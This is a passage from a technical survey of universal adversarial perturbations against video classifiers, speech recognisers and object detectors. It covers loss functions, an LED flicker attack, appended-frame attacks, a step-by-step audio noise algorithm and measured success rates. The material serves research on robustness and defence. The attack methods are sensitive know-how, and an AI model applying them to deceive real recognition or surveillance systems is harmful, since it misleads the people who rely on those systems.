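The first part of the loss is small when the correct label of a target clip has a low probability, and the second is small when the other clips keep their correct labels. With natural logarithms, a target clip adds 2.30 to the loss if its correct label has a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. A clip of any other class adds 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 at 0.1. The weight λ was normally 1.

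The outer sum covers all 16 circular shifts of the noise clip. Here p⁽ᵒ⁾ is the clip shifted by o frames, with the frames that drop off one end returning at the other. The generator therefore trains on sequences such as p₅ to p₁₆ followed by p₁ to p₄. The sum averages over shifts in time, as Athalye and colleagues averaged over changes of viewpoint.

The first dataset was UCF-101, which has 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 actions. The target class was applying lipstick. When the attacker knew the clip boundaries, noise trained without the second part of the loss made C3D misclassify 84.0% of lipstick clips. However, C3D labelled only 45.2% of the other clips correctly, compared with 91.8% without any attack. With both parts of the loss, C3D misclassified 84.5% of lipstick clips and labelled 88.0% of the others correctly.

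The circular step made the difference once the starting frame was unknown. The second dataset, Jester, contains 27 hand gestures. The figures give the share of target clips that C3D misclassified, and those for unshifted and circular noise are averages over all 16 offsets:

| Target class | No attack | Unshifted noise | Circular noise | One pattern on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 4.5% | 68.3% | 84% | 87.6% |
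| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 12.9% | 52.4% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | 6.3% | 57.8% | 79.0% | 70.9% |

Misaligned noise still did considerable damage on average, even though it failed at most offsets on the example clip. Misalignment weakened the noise more on Jester, where the classes differ mainly in movement, than on UCF-101, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action and the circular noise hardly changed from frame to frame.

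That similarity suggested a simpler attack that adds the same two-dimensional pattern to every frame. Shifting the pattern in time changes nothing, so timing no longer matters. A fixed pattern is a special case of circular noise and should not do better than the best circular clip. It had a small lead on UCF-101, but it left only 83.4% of videos from the other classes correctly classified, compared with 87.5% for circular noise. It did worst on the shaking hand, a gesture with no close neighbour among the other classes, where the share of other gestures classified correctly fell from 89.9% to 54.8%, making the attack hardly stealthy. Li and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put such a pattern on a transparent film over the camera lens, but all their tests were digital.

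The fixed pattern is still in use. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) adds the same pattern to every frame to disrupt models that follow an object chosen in the first frame. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026), which uses universal noise to stop generative models from imitating a person's videos, found one repeated pattern too weak against encoders that compress several frames together. It instead optimises a sequence of noise frames jointly over a sliding window.

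### A flickering light

A lamp can change the colour and brightness of a whole scene, but it cannot project a fine pattern onto the camera's sensor. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, therefore restricted the perturbation to one colour offset per frame, applied to every pixel. The offset changes from frame to frame, so the video flickers. Their main target was I3D, a convolutional network that they ran on 90-frame clips of 224 by 224 pixels. Each clip has about 13.5 million values, but the perturbation has only 270, one each for red, green and blue in every frame.

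Two penalties in the loss make the flicker less noticeable. The thickness penalty D₁ limits the size of the offsets, and the roughness penalty D₂ limits how fast they change. With T frames and the sums running over frames and colours,

$$D_1=\frac{1}{3T}\sum\delta_t^2,\qquad D_2=\frac{1}{3T}\sum\Big[(\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)^2+(\delta_{t+1}-2\delta_t+\delta_{t-1})^2\Big]$$

The last term discourages spikes. To report their results, Pony and colleagues define thickness as the average absolute offset and roughness as the average absolute change between frames, both as a percentage of the pixel range. The repeating sequences (4, 4, −4, −4) and (4, −4, 4, −4) both have a thickness of 4, but the first has a roughness of 4 and the second has a roughness of 8. On one juggling video, minimising only thickness gave a thickness of 3.0% and a roughness of 4.8%, while minimising only roughness gave a thickness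 of 7.5% and a roughness of 2.2%. The researchers found the second flicker harder to notice, although its offsets were on average more than twice as large.

The rest of the loss falls to zero once a wrong class leads the correct one by a set margin. From then on, the optimisation only makes the flicker smaller and smoother. The confidence threshold of Metzen and colleagues similarly stopped their attack from optimising pixels that already had the intended label.

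The videos came from Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 human actions. The results on I3D include only videos that it had labelled correctly before the attack:

| One flicker computed for | Misclassified | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| All videos of one class (average of 100 classes) | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Videos of all classes | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
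| Videos of all classes, unknown starting frame | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

The per-class result had a standard deviation of 11.7 percentage points. For the last row, the attacker shifted the flicker by a random number of frames at each training step, which needs less computation than the circular step. Not knowing the starting frame reduced success by about ten points. Making the flicker universal was a much bigger handicap for the attacker, since the average offset grew from 1% of the pixel range to 15.5%, or about 40 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

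With offsets that large, even a random flicker is harmful. Pony and colleagues compared random and optimised flickers at several limits on the largest offset. At 20% of the range, or 51 levels, a random flicker that jumped between the two extreme values fooled I3D on 48.0% of videos, so optimisation accounts for only part of the optimised flicker's 93.0%. When they shuffled the optimised offsets among frames and colours, the fooling rate fell to 42.0%. The network's prediction therefore depends on the order of brightness changes, even though these contain no shapes. At a limit of 5%, about 13 levels, the optimised flicker fooled I3D on 26.2% of videos and the random one on 12.2%. Noise with spatial detail did far more damage to C3D at a budget of 10, though on different data.

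They then tried the attack in a room, using a colour-changing LED bulb controlled by a computer over Wi-Fi and a camera recording at 25 frames per second. A bulb cannot emit negative light, so they set its normal brightness to about half the maximum and varied it up and down from there. They also corrected for the camera's colour response, and smoothed the flicker because the bulb takes time to change. In one scene, a flicker prepared from an earlier recording of a similar scene made I3D label ironing as drawing. The label changed after a delay, because the flicker takes 3.6 seconds to fill a 90-frame clip.

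A second set of demonstrations used a universal flicker that did not depend on the scene or the starting frame. People in the room could see it. Pony and colleagues published example videos but no success rate, so the demonstrations show that the attack can work through a camera, but not how often it does. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), which identified no other physical attack on action recognition, gives 93% as the bulb's result, but that figure comes from the digital test in which the flicker and the clip started together. *NetFlick* (2023) later extended the idea to neural networks that compress video, again with an LED bulb.

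### One frame out of 32

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, tested whether changing a single frame, rather than every frame, could fool a video classifier. They perturbed one frame at a time in 32-frame clips and measured how often the label changed. On two of their three networks, some positions were much more vulnerable than others. These were every fourth frame from 3 to 31 for a version of I3D, and every fourth frame from 1 to 29 for SlowFast.

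They traced the pattern to the way each network shortens the clip. I3D's first layer combines five neighbouring frames and moves forward two frames at a time. The next layer keeps only every second result, so 32 frames become eight steps. The average size of the weights on the five frames was 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame of each group receives more than half of the total. Noise in that frame passes almost undiluted into one of the eight steps, whereas noise in most other frames has little influence.

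SlowFast has two branches, one that processes all 32 frames and one that processes every fourth. The weak positions are exactly the eight frames that both branches use. The third network, ir-CSN, does not skip frames in its first layers. It was vulnerable at nearly every position, and somewhat more so at the two ends. Skipping frames therefore concentrates the weakness in a few positions.

To make the noise universal, Hwang and colleagues averaged the gradient over up to 1,500 videos, then tested the noise on 1,000 others. Noise with a budget of 32, added to the most vulnerable frame, fooled all three networks on more than 80% of videos. Optimising the noise on 500 videos for several vulnerable positions at once worked better, fooling I3D and SlowFast on more than 90% of videos.

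Here the regular spacing of the weak positions also solves the timing problem. In every 32 frames of the stream, the attacker perturbs four whose numbers leave different remainders when divided by 4, most simply frames 1 to 4, then 33 to 36, and so on. If the model's window starts at frame 5, it contains frames 5 to 36, and the noise falls on positions 29 to 32, which include a weak position for SlowFast (29) and one for I3D (31). The same holds for any other starting frame, so the attacker does not need to train on shifted clips. With 1,000 training videos, this version fooled both networks on more than 70% of videos at every budget tested, from 32 to 64. It depends on knowing how the model skips frames, and would need a different design for a network without weak positions.

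### Extra frames at the end

Someone who uploads a video can also lengthen it. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, added frames with the words "thanks for watching" and put noise only on those, leaving the original frames unchanged. Clips grew from 24 to 28 frames. They compared this with noise on the original frames, using six networks and two datasets, UCF-101 and HMDB-51, which has 51 actions. These are the fooling rates for universal noise:

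| Network | Original frames, UCF-101 | Extra frames, UCF-101 | Original frames, HMDB-51 | Extra frames, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3D | 20.7% | 98.4% | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| C3D | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| I3D-ResNet | 95.4% | 98.1% | 93.0% | 97.8% |
| ResNet3D | 45.2% | 96.6% | 58.6% | 94.1% |
| I3D-Inception | 2.6% | 69.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| CNN+LSTM | 18.1% | 47.1% | 69.6% | 45.7% |

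On four of the networks, adding a few frames changed the label almost every time, even though the 24 original frames were untouched. These networks combine evidence from the whole clip into one label, and nothing in that process excludes an end card unrelated to the action.

Chen and colleagues attribute the high rates to the extra frames being the same in every video. They argue that these frames make the clips more alike and move them all closer to a decision boundary, so the noise updates for different videos point in more similar directions and cancel each other less. This explanation is plausible, but they illustrated it with a diagram and did not measure the directions. The extra frames also carried stronger noise in most of the UCF-101 comparisons (an average size of 0.25 against 0.11 on P3D, for example), which may explain some of the advantage.

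The CNN+LSTM network applies an image network to each frame and then passes the results, in order, through a component with a memory. One universal pattern fooled it less than half the time, even though the last frames might be expected to influence it most. Noise computed separately for each video and placed on the extra frames fooled it every time, and fooled I3D-Inception in at least 99.5% of cases. The ending alone can therefore make both networks go wrong, but the attack lacked a single ending that worked for most videos.

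This method avoids the problem of an unknown starting frame only if the model's clip includes the end of the video, as it did for all the networks in the experiment. A system that takes its clips from the middle of a long upload would miss the ending, and a live stream has no ending to extend.

### Size, visibility and success

The four approaches spread their changes very differently. In the table, all success rates except the last are for an unknown starting frame:

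| Attack | What changes | Size on the 0 to 255 scale | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular noise | Every pixel of every frame | At most 10 | 79% to 85% of one target class |
| Flicker | One colour offset for each frame | 46 on average | 83% of videos |
| One-frame noise | 4 of every 32 frames | At most 32 to 64 | Over 70% of videos |
| Extra frames | 4 frames added to 24 | No comparable limit | 2% to 98% of videos, ending included |

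Averaged over a whole clip, the one-frame attack at a budget of 32 changes each value by at most 4 levels, circular noise by at most 10, and the flicker by at most 46. The flicker needs the largest changes because it has so few values to adjust. It is also the only one of the four that its inventors tested through a camera. Small differences between the success rates mean little, because the rates come from different networks and datasets and circular noise is also meant to leave the other classes unaffected.

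There is less evidence on visibility. Li and colleagues judged their noise mostly imperceptible. Hwang and colleagues showed 15 people pairs of original and perturbed videos. The viewers hardly ever noticed a single perturbed frame, which lasts 33 or 40 milliseconds, but easily noticed the flicker. However, the perturbed frames carried input-specific noise with a budget of at most 16. The universal noise is two to four times as strong, and the version for an unknown starting frame repeats it several times in every clip, so the test does not show that viewers would fail to notice it. Extra frames are plainly visible, and the attacker relies on people taking them for an ordinary ending.

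### Video classifiers in 2026

All these attacks depend on how a network combines frames, so changing the frame order looked like a promising defence. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that networks tolerate some reordering while adversarial noise stops working, and proposed averaging the predictions over several shuffled versions of a clip. This defence would not affect an attack that adds the same pattern to every frame, because shuffling leaves the noise unchanged.

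Shuffling looks less effective as a general defence in newer tests. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks and defences on 100 Kinetics-400 videos. Shuffling reduced the success of a standard gradient attack only from 93.0% to 92.8%, while rotating the frames, the best defence against that attack, reduced it to 79.4%. Shuffling helped more against a weaker attack, lowering its success from 87.5% to 66.3%.

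Without a defence, 15 of the 19 classifiers in Plinskiy and colleagues' main comparison, including recent transformers, had an average attack success rate above 60%, with a budget of 8 for the white-box attacks. UniFormerV2 had the highest accuracy on clean videos, 86.7%, and an attack success rate of 68.9%. TAdaFormer, which adjusts how it combines frames to suit each video, had the lowest attack success rate, 49.5%, and some older networks that combine frames in simple ways also did comparatively well. They conclude that robustness depends more on how a model pools evidence over time than on whether it is convolutional or a transformer. Their averages show that current classifiers remain fragile, but they mostly reflect input-specific attacks, so they don't measure how often one fixed perturbation would succeed. Other work has focused on universal noise for video models that the attacker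 has never accessed, including *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023), whose noise works at any time shift and clip length.

Success rates are now available for physical attacks. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) optimised printed textures to keep working as the camera and the object move, then filmed them. The textures changed the output of V-JEPA 2, a current video model, in 28.2% of cases when it was recognising an action and 32.1% when it was predicting the next one. Textures optimised by averaging over random distortions, as Athalye and colleagues did, succeeded in 23.1% and 28.6% of cases.

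## 2019 to 2021: universal noise against speech recognition

Neekhara and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the character error rate (CER) was above 0.5, because a transcript, unlike a video classifier's label, can be slightly wrong.

The command "turn on the lights" has 18 characters, including spaces. Nine edits give a CER of exactly 0.5, so a successful attack needs at least ten:

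| Transcript of the perturbed recording | Edits | CER | WER | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn on the light | 1 | 6% | 25% | no |
| turn off the lights | 2 | 11% | 25% | no |
| turn on the lights please now | 11 | 61% | 50% | yes |
| (nothing) | 18 | 100% | 100% | yes |

Under this rule, an attack that produces "turn off the lights" counts as a failure even though it reverses the command, while one that adds two harmless words counts as a success. CER suits an attacker who wants to make transcripts unreadable, but it doesn't reliably show whether their meaning has changed.

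WER has the same problem. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said". After an untargeted attack, a recogniser transcribed these 13 words as 22, which still included "himself", "better" and "anything else he said". Turning one text into the other takes 16 edits, so the WER is 123%, even though nearly half of the original words survived. Lu and colleagues therefore chose a harder goal, a single noise pattern that makes the recogniser write the same chosen text for every recording.

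### Noise that garbles any recording

Neekhara and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla, with full access to the model. They started from the image-by-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which pushes each image across the nearest decision boundary. A recogniser makes a decision for every frame, a slice of sound lasting a few hundredths of a second, so a recording has no single boundary to cross. They replaced that step with a search for a small extra noise r that minimises

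$$J(r)=c\,\|r\|^2-L_{\mathrm{CTC}}\big(f(x_i+v+r),\,C(x_i)\big)$$

Here v is the universal noise so far, x_i is the current recording, C(x_i) is the model's own transcript of the clean version, and f gives the model's probabilities for each frame. L_CTC is the loss used to train such recognisers, and it is high when those probabilities make the clean transcript unlikely. The first term keeps the extra noise small, and the constant c was 0.5. The algorithm works as follows:

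1. Add v to the recording and compare the new transcript with the clean one. If the CER already exceeds 0.5, go to the next recording.
2. Otherwise, start with r at zero. Move every sample of r by a fixed step in the direction that lowers J, and repeat until the CER exceeds 0.5.
3. Add r to v, then cut any sample of v that is over the budget back to the limit.
4. After a pass through the training recordings, measure the success rate on held-out recordings, and make another pass if it is too low.

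The search needs no human transcripts, because it moves the model's output away from the model's own original transcript. Neekhara and colleagues used 5,000 recordings from Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection of English speech. Their noise had 150,000 samples, or about nine seconds. They trimmed it for shorter recordings and padded it with silence for longer ones.

They also tried the noise computed on DeepSpeech against a second recogniser, based on the WaveNet architecture. The table gives the results on recordings not used for training. The budget is in units of 16-bit audio, in which samples run from −32,768 to 32,767, and the loudness compares the peak of the noise with the peak of the speech:

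| Budget | Relative peak loudness | DeepSpeech: success | DeepSpeech: mean CER | WaveNet: success | WaveNet: mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% | 0.64 | – | – |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 0.82 | 27.0% | 0.37 |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 0.95 | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 1.11 | 42.1% | 0.47 |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 1.07 | 63.3% | 0.60 |

At a budget of 300, less than 1% of full scale, the noise ruined the transcripts of 89.06% of new recordings and 89.52% of training recordings, so there was almost no overfitting. Louder noise was no more effective on DeepSpeech. The mean character error rate (CER) of 1.11 shows that the noise often made the model write extra text.

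Random noise with the same peak did far less damage to DeepSpeech, but Neekhara and colleagues report no such control for WaveNet. The attack's success on WaveNet kept rising with loudness, so some of the 63.3% at the loudest setting could be ordinary sensitivity to noise. The universal noise still clearly transferred in part, as untargeted noise did between segmentation models.

The noise always started at the same moment as the recording. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) notes that early universal noise for speech typically needed such precise alignment. This makes it hard to use on live speech. When a recording is longer than the noise, the effect on the part after the noise ends depends on how the recogniser turns sound into text.

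### Three ways of turning sound into text

Modern recognisers begin with an encoder, a network that turns the recording into a sequence of vectors h₁ to h_T, one for each frame. A decoder then turns these vectors into letters or word fragments, called labels. This is hard because there are many more frames than labels, and nobody marks in advance which frames belong to which label.

**Connectionist temporal classification (CTC)** makes one choice per frame. The options are all the labels plus a blank, which means that the frame adds nothing. To obtain the text, the decoder merges identical neighbours and then deletes the blanks. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, illustrate this with the word "see" spread over ten frames. Writing the blank as a dash, one valid sequence is

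s – – e e – e e – –

The first two e's merge into one, as do the last two, and the blank between the pairs keeps them apart. Many other sequences also produce "see", so the probability of a text C is the sum over all sequences A that produce it:

$$P(C\mid X)=\sum_{A}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid h_t)$$

The CTC loss is minus the logarithm of this sum. Suppose a recording has two frames, and for each frame the model gives the letter "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank (–) a probability of 0.4. The sequences "a a", "a –" and "– a" all produce the text "a", so its total probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84 and its loss is 0.17. Only "– –" produces an empty text, with a probability of 0.16.

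Each factor in the product depends on the encoder's vector for one frame and not on the decoder's earlier outputs. The encoder may combine information from many frames, so a sound can still influence the vectors of neighbouring frames.

Graves (2012) introduced the **recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T)** in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. It adds a second network, the prediction network, which summarises the labels written so far. The decoder combines that summary with the current frame and picks a label or a blank. It can write several labels on the same frame, and moves to the next frame when it picks a blank.

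For "see" over seven frames, Prabhavalkar and colleagues give the sequence

– s – – – e e – – –

The decoder writes an "s" in frame 2, both e's in frame 5, and nothing in frames 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. As with CTC, decoding ends only when the decoder has processed the last frame.

**Listen, Attend and Spell (LAS)** drops the frame-by-frame order. In the design that Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015) described in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, the encoder first processes the whole recording. For each label i, the decoder then gives every frame t a score e, which measures how relevant the frame is to what comes next. It converts the scores into weights and blends the frames accordingly:

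$$\alpha_{i,t}=\frac{\exp(e_{i,t})}{\sum_{t'}\exp(e_{i,t'})},\qquad c_i=\sum_t \alpha_{i,t}\,h_t$$

From the blend c_i and the labels already written, the decoder chooses the next label. It stops when it chooses a special end-of-sentence symbol.

The weights add up to 1, so when one frame gains weight, the others lose it. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, three frames receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. If noise raises the first score to 8, that frame receives 99.9%, and the other two hardly matter even though their scores have not changed. Chan and colleagues observed that a trained model usually puts nearly all the weight on a few frames and moves forward through the recording. The model learns this pattern from data, and no rule forces the decoder to reach the end of the recording before it stops.

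### Replacing the whole transcript

Lu and colleagues compared the three decoders under the same attack. All three recognisers used a Conformer encoder, which combines convolution with attention between frames. Each had 9 to 10 million parameters and was trained on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of English audiobooks. On unperturbed speech, their WER was 2.6% to 4.9% on the cleaner of two test sets and 6.4% to 8.7% on the harder one.

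The attacker had full access to each model and minimised its usual training loss for the target text, averaged over batches of 1,024 recordings. The noise lasted four seconds. The additive version overlapped the start of the recording, while the prepended version came before the speech and left it unchanged. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the target text exactly.

Lu and colleagues wanted to find out whether such noise exists, and did not try to hide it from listeners. They set the perturbation limit at 32,768, the full signal range of 16-bit audio and about 109 times the 300 that Neekhara and colleagues needed. Most of the noise was loud, and against RNN-T and CTC the additive noise peaked at twice the amplitude of the speech (6 dB above it).

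Each cell gives the success rate on the cleaner test set, then on the more difficult one. The loudness figures are for the cleaner set:

| Decoder | Target | Additive: success | Additive: peak | Prepended: success | Prepended: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | empty text | 99.4% / 99.7% | −7.7 dB | 99.5% / 99.4% | −30.9 dB |
| LAS | "thank you" | 98.7% / 99.5% | −0.6 dB | 99.9% / 99.9% | −23.5 dB |
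| RNN-T | empty text | 14.7% / 19.0% | +6.0 dB | 41.2% / 47.4% | −3.5 dB |
| RNN-T | "thank you" | 1.9% / 2.8% | +6.0 dB | 35.7% / 37.8% | −0.2 dB |
| CTC | empty text | 3.3% / 4.8% | +6.0 dB | 1.3% / 1.0% | −4.7 dB |
| CTC | "thank you" | 0% / 0% | +6.0 dB | 0% / 0.1% | −0.3 dB |

LAS failed almost every time. It was vulnerable even without the huge budget, since the prepended noise that silenced it peaked at −30.9 dB, about as quiet as the noise against DeepSpeech. The budget makes CTC's resistance more convincing, because an attacker who could use the full range of the audio format made it write "thank you" for only two of the 5,559 test recordings.

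A chart of LAS's attention weights for one perturbed recording shows all the attention on the opening seconds, where the noise is. The decoder writes the target text, then the end-of-sentence symbol, and never uses the rest of the recording. The attacker only has to draw attention away from the real speech until the decoder ends the sentence, without needing to mask that speech. From 2024 onwards, researchers used even shorter sounds to silence or redirect Whisper, which also has an attention decoder, and other speech foundation models.

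This weak dependence on the recording also causes errors without an attack. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that attention models do badly on long or noisy recordings, where CTC's left-to-right order helps. In a control test, Lu and colleagues put four seconds of pure silence before each recording in the cleaner set. As under attack, LAS degraded most and CTC least. The WER of LAS rose from 4.9% to 11.9% and that of RNN-T from 2.6% to 4.5%, while CTC stayed at 3.6%.

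CTC has no equivalent shortcut. For the text to be empty, the blank must be the output in every frame, including the clean ones after the noise. If just ten of those frames carry clear letters and the blank has a probability of 0.01 in each, the empty text has a probability of at most 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, however well the noise works during its four seconds. The noise could in principle affect later frames through the encoder, but here it evidently did not change them enough.

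The few successes against CTC may also be weak evidence. Four seconds of noise at twice the amplitude of the speech can completely drown out a short recording, so an empty transcript would be a reasonable output. Lu and colleagues did not test random noise of the same loudness as a control. The "thank you" target is stronger evidence, because random noise is very unlikely to produce that phrase.

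### Long recordings

RNN-T also processes every frame, so the success of additive noise in forcing an empty transcript dropped sharply once recordings were longer than the four seconds of noise. After the noise ended, the decoder received clean speech and began producing text.

Prepended noise worked about equally well on recordings of every length. The decoder still receives all of the speech with no noise over it, so the noise cannot work by drowning out the speech. Lu and colleagues suggest that it puts the decoder into a bad internal state, after which the decoder fails to match the speech to any text.

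This explanation fits "thank you" better than the empty transcript. The prediction network changes its state only when the decoder writes a label. If the transcript stays empty, the network is still in its starting state when the speech begins, so the noise probably has to act through the encoder. But the CTC recogniser had the same type of encoder and almost never failed. The experiment shows that prepending is the better attack on RNN-T, but it doesn't establish why.

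This attack depended heavily on loudness. With a budget of 4,000, and a peak about 12 dB below the speech, prepended noise made RNN-T return an empty transcript for 28.6% of the cleaner recordings and 31.3% of the more difficult ones. At a budget of 2,000, it succeeded on only 3.3% and 3.7%. Even this quieter noise was about 14 dB louder than the noise that ruined 89% of DeepSpeech's transcripts, which illustrates how much harder it is to force a specific transcript than to cause errors.

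For LAS, Lu and colleagues also tested whether the noise had to be optimised over many recordings. They optimised separate additive noise for each of five random training recordings, with empty text as the target. On average, this noise succeeded on only 0.7% of new recordings in the cleaner set and 2.7% in the more difficult one. Noise that captures the decoder's attention for one speaker and sentence therefore usually fails to do so for others, unless the attacker optimises it over many recordings.

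### Long targets

The length of the target mattered even for LAS, the easiest of the three to attack. These are the results with prepended noise:

| Target | Words | Success, cleaner set | Success, difficult set |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty text | 0 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| "hello" | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| "thank you" | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | 2 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| "to be or not to be" | 6 | 66.9% | 71.8% |
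| the same, followed by "that is the question" | 10 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| a sentence about Sisyphus | 26 | 0% | 0% |

Rare words are harder than common ones. The noise for "carpe diem" peaked 12 dB higher than the noise for "thank you" and still succeeded less often.

Some decline with length is inevitable under exact matching, because one wrong word makes the attack fail. If each word of "to be or not to be" came out right independently, the phrase's 66.9% success rate would imply about 93.5% per word, and a ten-word phrase would succeed about 51% of the time. The actual rate for ten words was 1.6%, so something else must also limit the attack.

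One possible explanation is that the noise was too short. Lu and colleagues noticed that their noise contained sounds resembling the target words. If the noise works partly by imitating speech, it would have to fit 26 words into four seconds, which is more than six words per second. All their experiments used four-second noise, so it is unclear whether longer noise could impose a longer sentence. The 0% figures mean only that the recogniser never produced the complete target, and it may still have transcribed the speech incorrectly.

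In segmentation, a single pattern could impose half a million chosen labels with 91% of them correct. A speech attack that imposes a few dozen chosen words has a much smaller target but is scored more strictly. Segmentation is scored pixel by pixel, while a transcript with 25 of 26 words right counts as a failure.

### The order changes for untargeted noise

Lu and colleagues also ran an untargeted attack in the manner of Neekhara and colleagues, with four seconds of additive noise that pushed each model away from the correct text. CTC now did worst:

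| Decoder | WER, cleaner set | WER, difficult set |
|---|---|---|
| LAS | 76.0% | 100.5% |
| RNN-T | 87.5% | 100.6% |
| CTC | 106.1% | 121.2% |

A WER above 100% means that the model inserted extra words. CTC's frame-by-frame prediction, which protects it from a takeover, may contribute to this because each frame of noise can add a spurious label. LAS may instead output a short wrong sentence and stop. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation or compare the result with equally loud random noise, so it is unclear how much of the damage is specifically adversarial.

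Studies of input-specific noise also give no consistent ranking. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) found encoder-decoder models such as LAS harder to attack than CTC models. Their WER stayed lower under an untargeted attack, and a targeted attack needed louder noise. According to the paper, this advantage may come from the greater depth of these networks, which can make gradients less useful to the attacker without making the model any safer. The resistance of CTC in the experiments of Lu and colleagues is therefore specific to attacks that use a fixed universal sound to replace the entire transcript.

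### Newer recognisers

In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Neekhara and colleagues to models newer than DeepSpeech and the small Conformers, computing separate universal noise for each model. They used SNRs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB and measured the increase in WER over clean speech. For the nine English models in their main comparison, the average increase ranged from 2.7 percentage points for a small Whisper model to 16.6 points for a large wav2vec 2.0 model that uses CTC. Input-specific noise at the same SNRs raised the WER by 31.1 to 88.5 points.

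The 89% success rate on DeepSpeech is larger than these increases but not directly comparable, because the measures differ. The averages also include three quieter settings, and the DeepSpeech noise was probably near the loud end of the range, because a relative peak loudness of −32 dB can correspond to an SNR of only about 12 dB.

The effect also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained to cope with varied recordings, universal noise raised the WER by 45.8 points on audiobooks but only about one point on TED talks, so the model is not robust in general. The 2019 search probably works well in some conditions and poorly in others, and an attack designed for the newer models could do better.

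Later work on universal noise has gone beyond spoiling transcripts to forcing chosen ones and attacking models that the attacker cannot access. *DUAP* (2026) attacks the transcript and the speaker's identity together. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses adversarial noise to protect private speech from automatic transcription, notes that universal perturbations still have to be so large that they noticeably degrade the audio.

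Prepended sounds have become much shorter and quieter. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) attacked 13 open recognisers with full access to each. Against eight encoder-decoder models, sounds of about two to three seconds replaced the whole transcript with a fixed sentence for 83.9% to 99.6% of new recordings. The sounds were limited to 5% of full scale, whereas Lu and colleagues allowed 100%. Liu and colleagues report no such replacement for CTC models, and they too note that CTC decoding confines a short sound's influence to its own part of the recording.

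That confinement doesn't prevent an attack that only adds a phrase to the transcript. In five CTC models, a one-second sound with a budget of 2% inserted a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript for 94.2% to 99.9% of recordings. The models then transcribed the real speech almost as well as before, with a WER of 1.1% to 4.4% relative to their clean transcripts. The exact-match rule used by Lu and colleagues would count all of these attacks as failures. Their near-zero success rates for CTC therefore show that the noise they found almost never replaced the whole transcript, but don't rule out inserting a false phrase before a correct transcript.

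## 2019 to 2025: perturbations that erase or invent objects in detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes, so an attacker can try to delete boxes, add false ones, or both. Deleting is usually harder, because one remaining box is enough to reveal an object.

### Every candidate box has to go

A detector scores far more boxes than it reports. YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, lays grids of several sizes over the image and proposes boxes in every cell. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv5 uses grids with 80, 40 and 20 cells per side and three boxes per cell, which makes 25,200 candidates. Each candidate's score is its objectness multiplied by the probability of its most likely class. A box around a car with an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.8 scores 0.72. If the detector discards boxes that score below 0.25, noise that affects only the objectness has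 to bring it below 0.3125 to erase this box.

To erase an object, the attacker must push every candidate box that covers it below the detector's confidence threshold. Non-maximum suppression deletes a box only if it overlaps a stronger remaining one, so once the noise has eliminated the strongest box, the next strongest takes its place. Suppose that 20 candidates cover a car and the noise pushes each below the threshold with a probability of 95%. If these outcomes were independent, all 20 would disappear only 36% of the time. In practice the attacker's chances are better, because overlapping boxes depend on nearly the same pixels and tend to fall below the threshold together.

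### Three ways to compute erasing noise

Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN can be attacked at their first stage, the region proposal network, which separates likely objects from background. The second stage classifies and adjusts only the proposed regions, so an object that the first stage takes for background never reaches it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) had already attacked the region proposal network, but they computed the noise separately for each image. They called the effect universal because it carried over to many detectors with the same component.

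*G-UAP* (Wu, Huang and Gao, 2019) used one fixed pattern to make the region proposal network mistake objects for background. Unlike some earlier attacks, it does not need a wrong label for every proposed region. It also does not depend on how many objects an image contains, so it suits noise that has to work on unknown images. The paper reports that the attack was effective on three detectors and two datasets, with some transfer between models. The method does not apply directly to one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which have no region proposal network.

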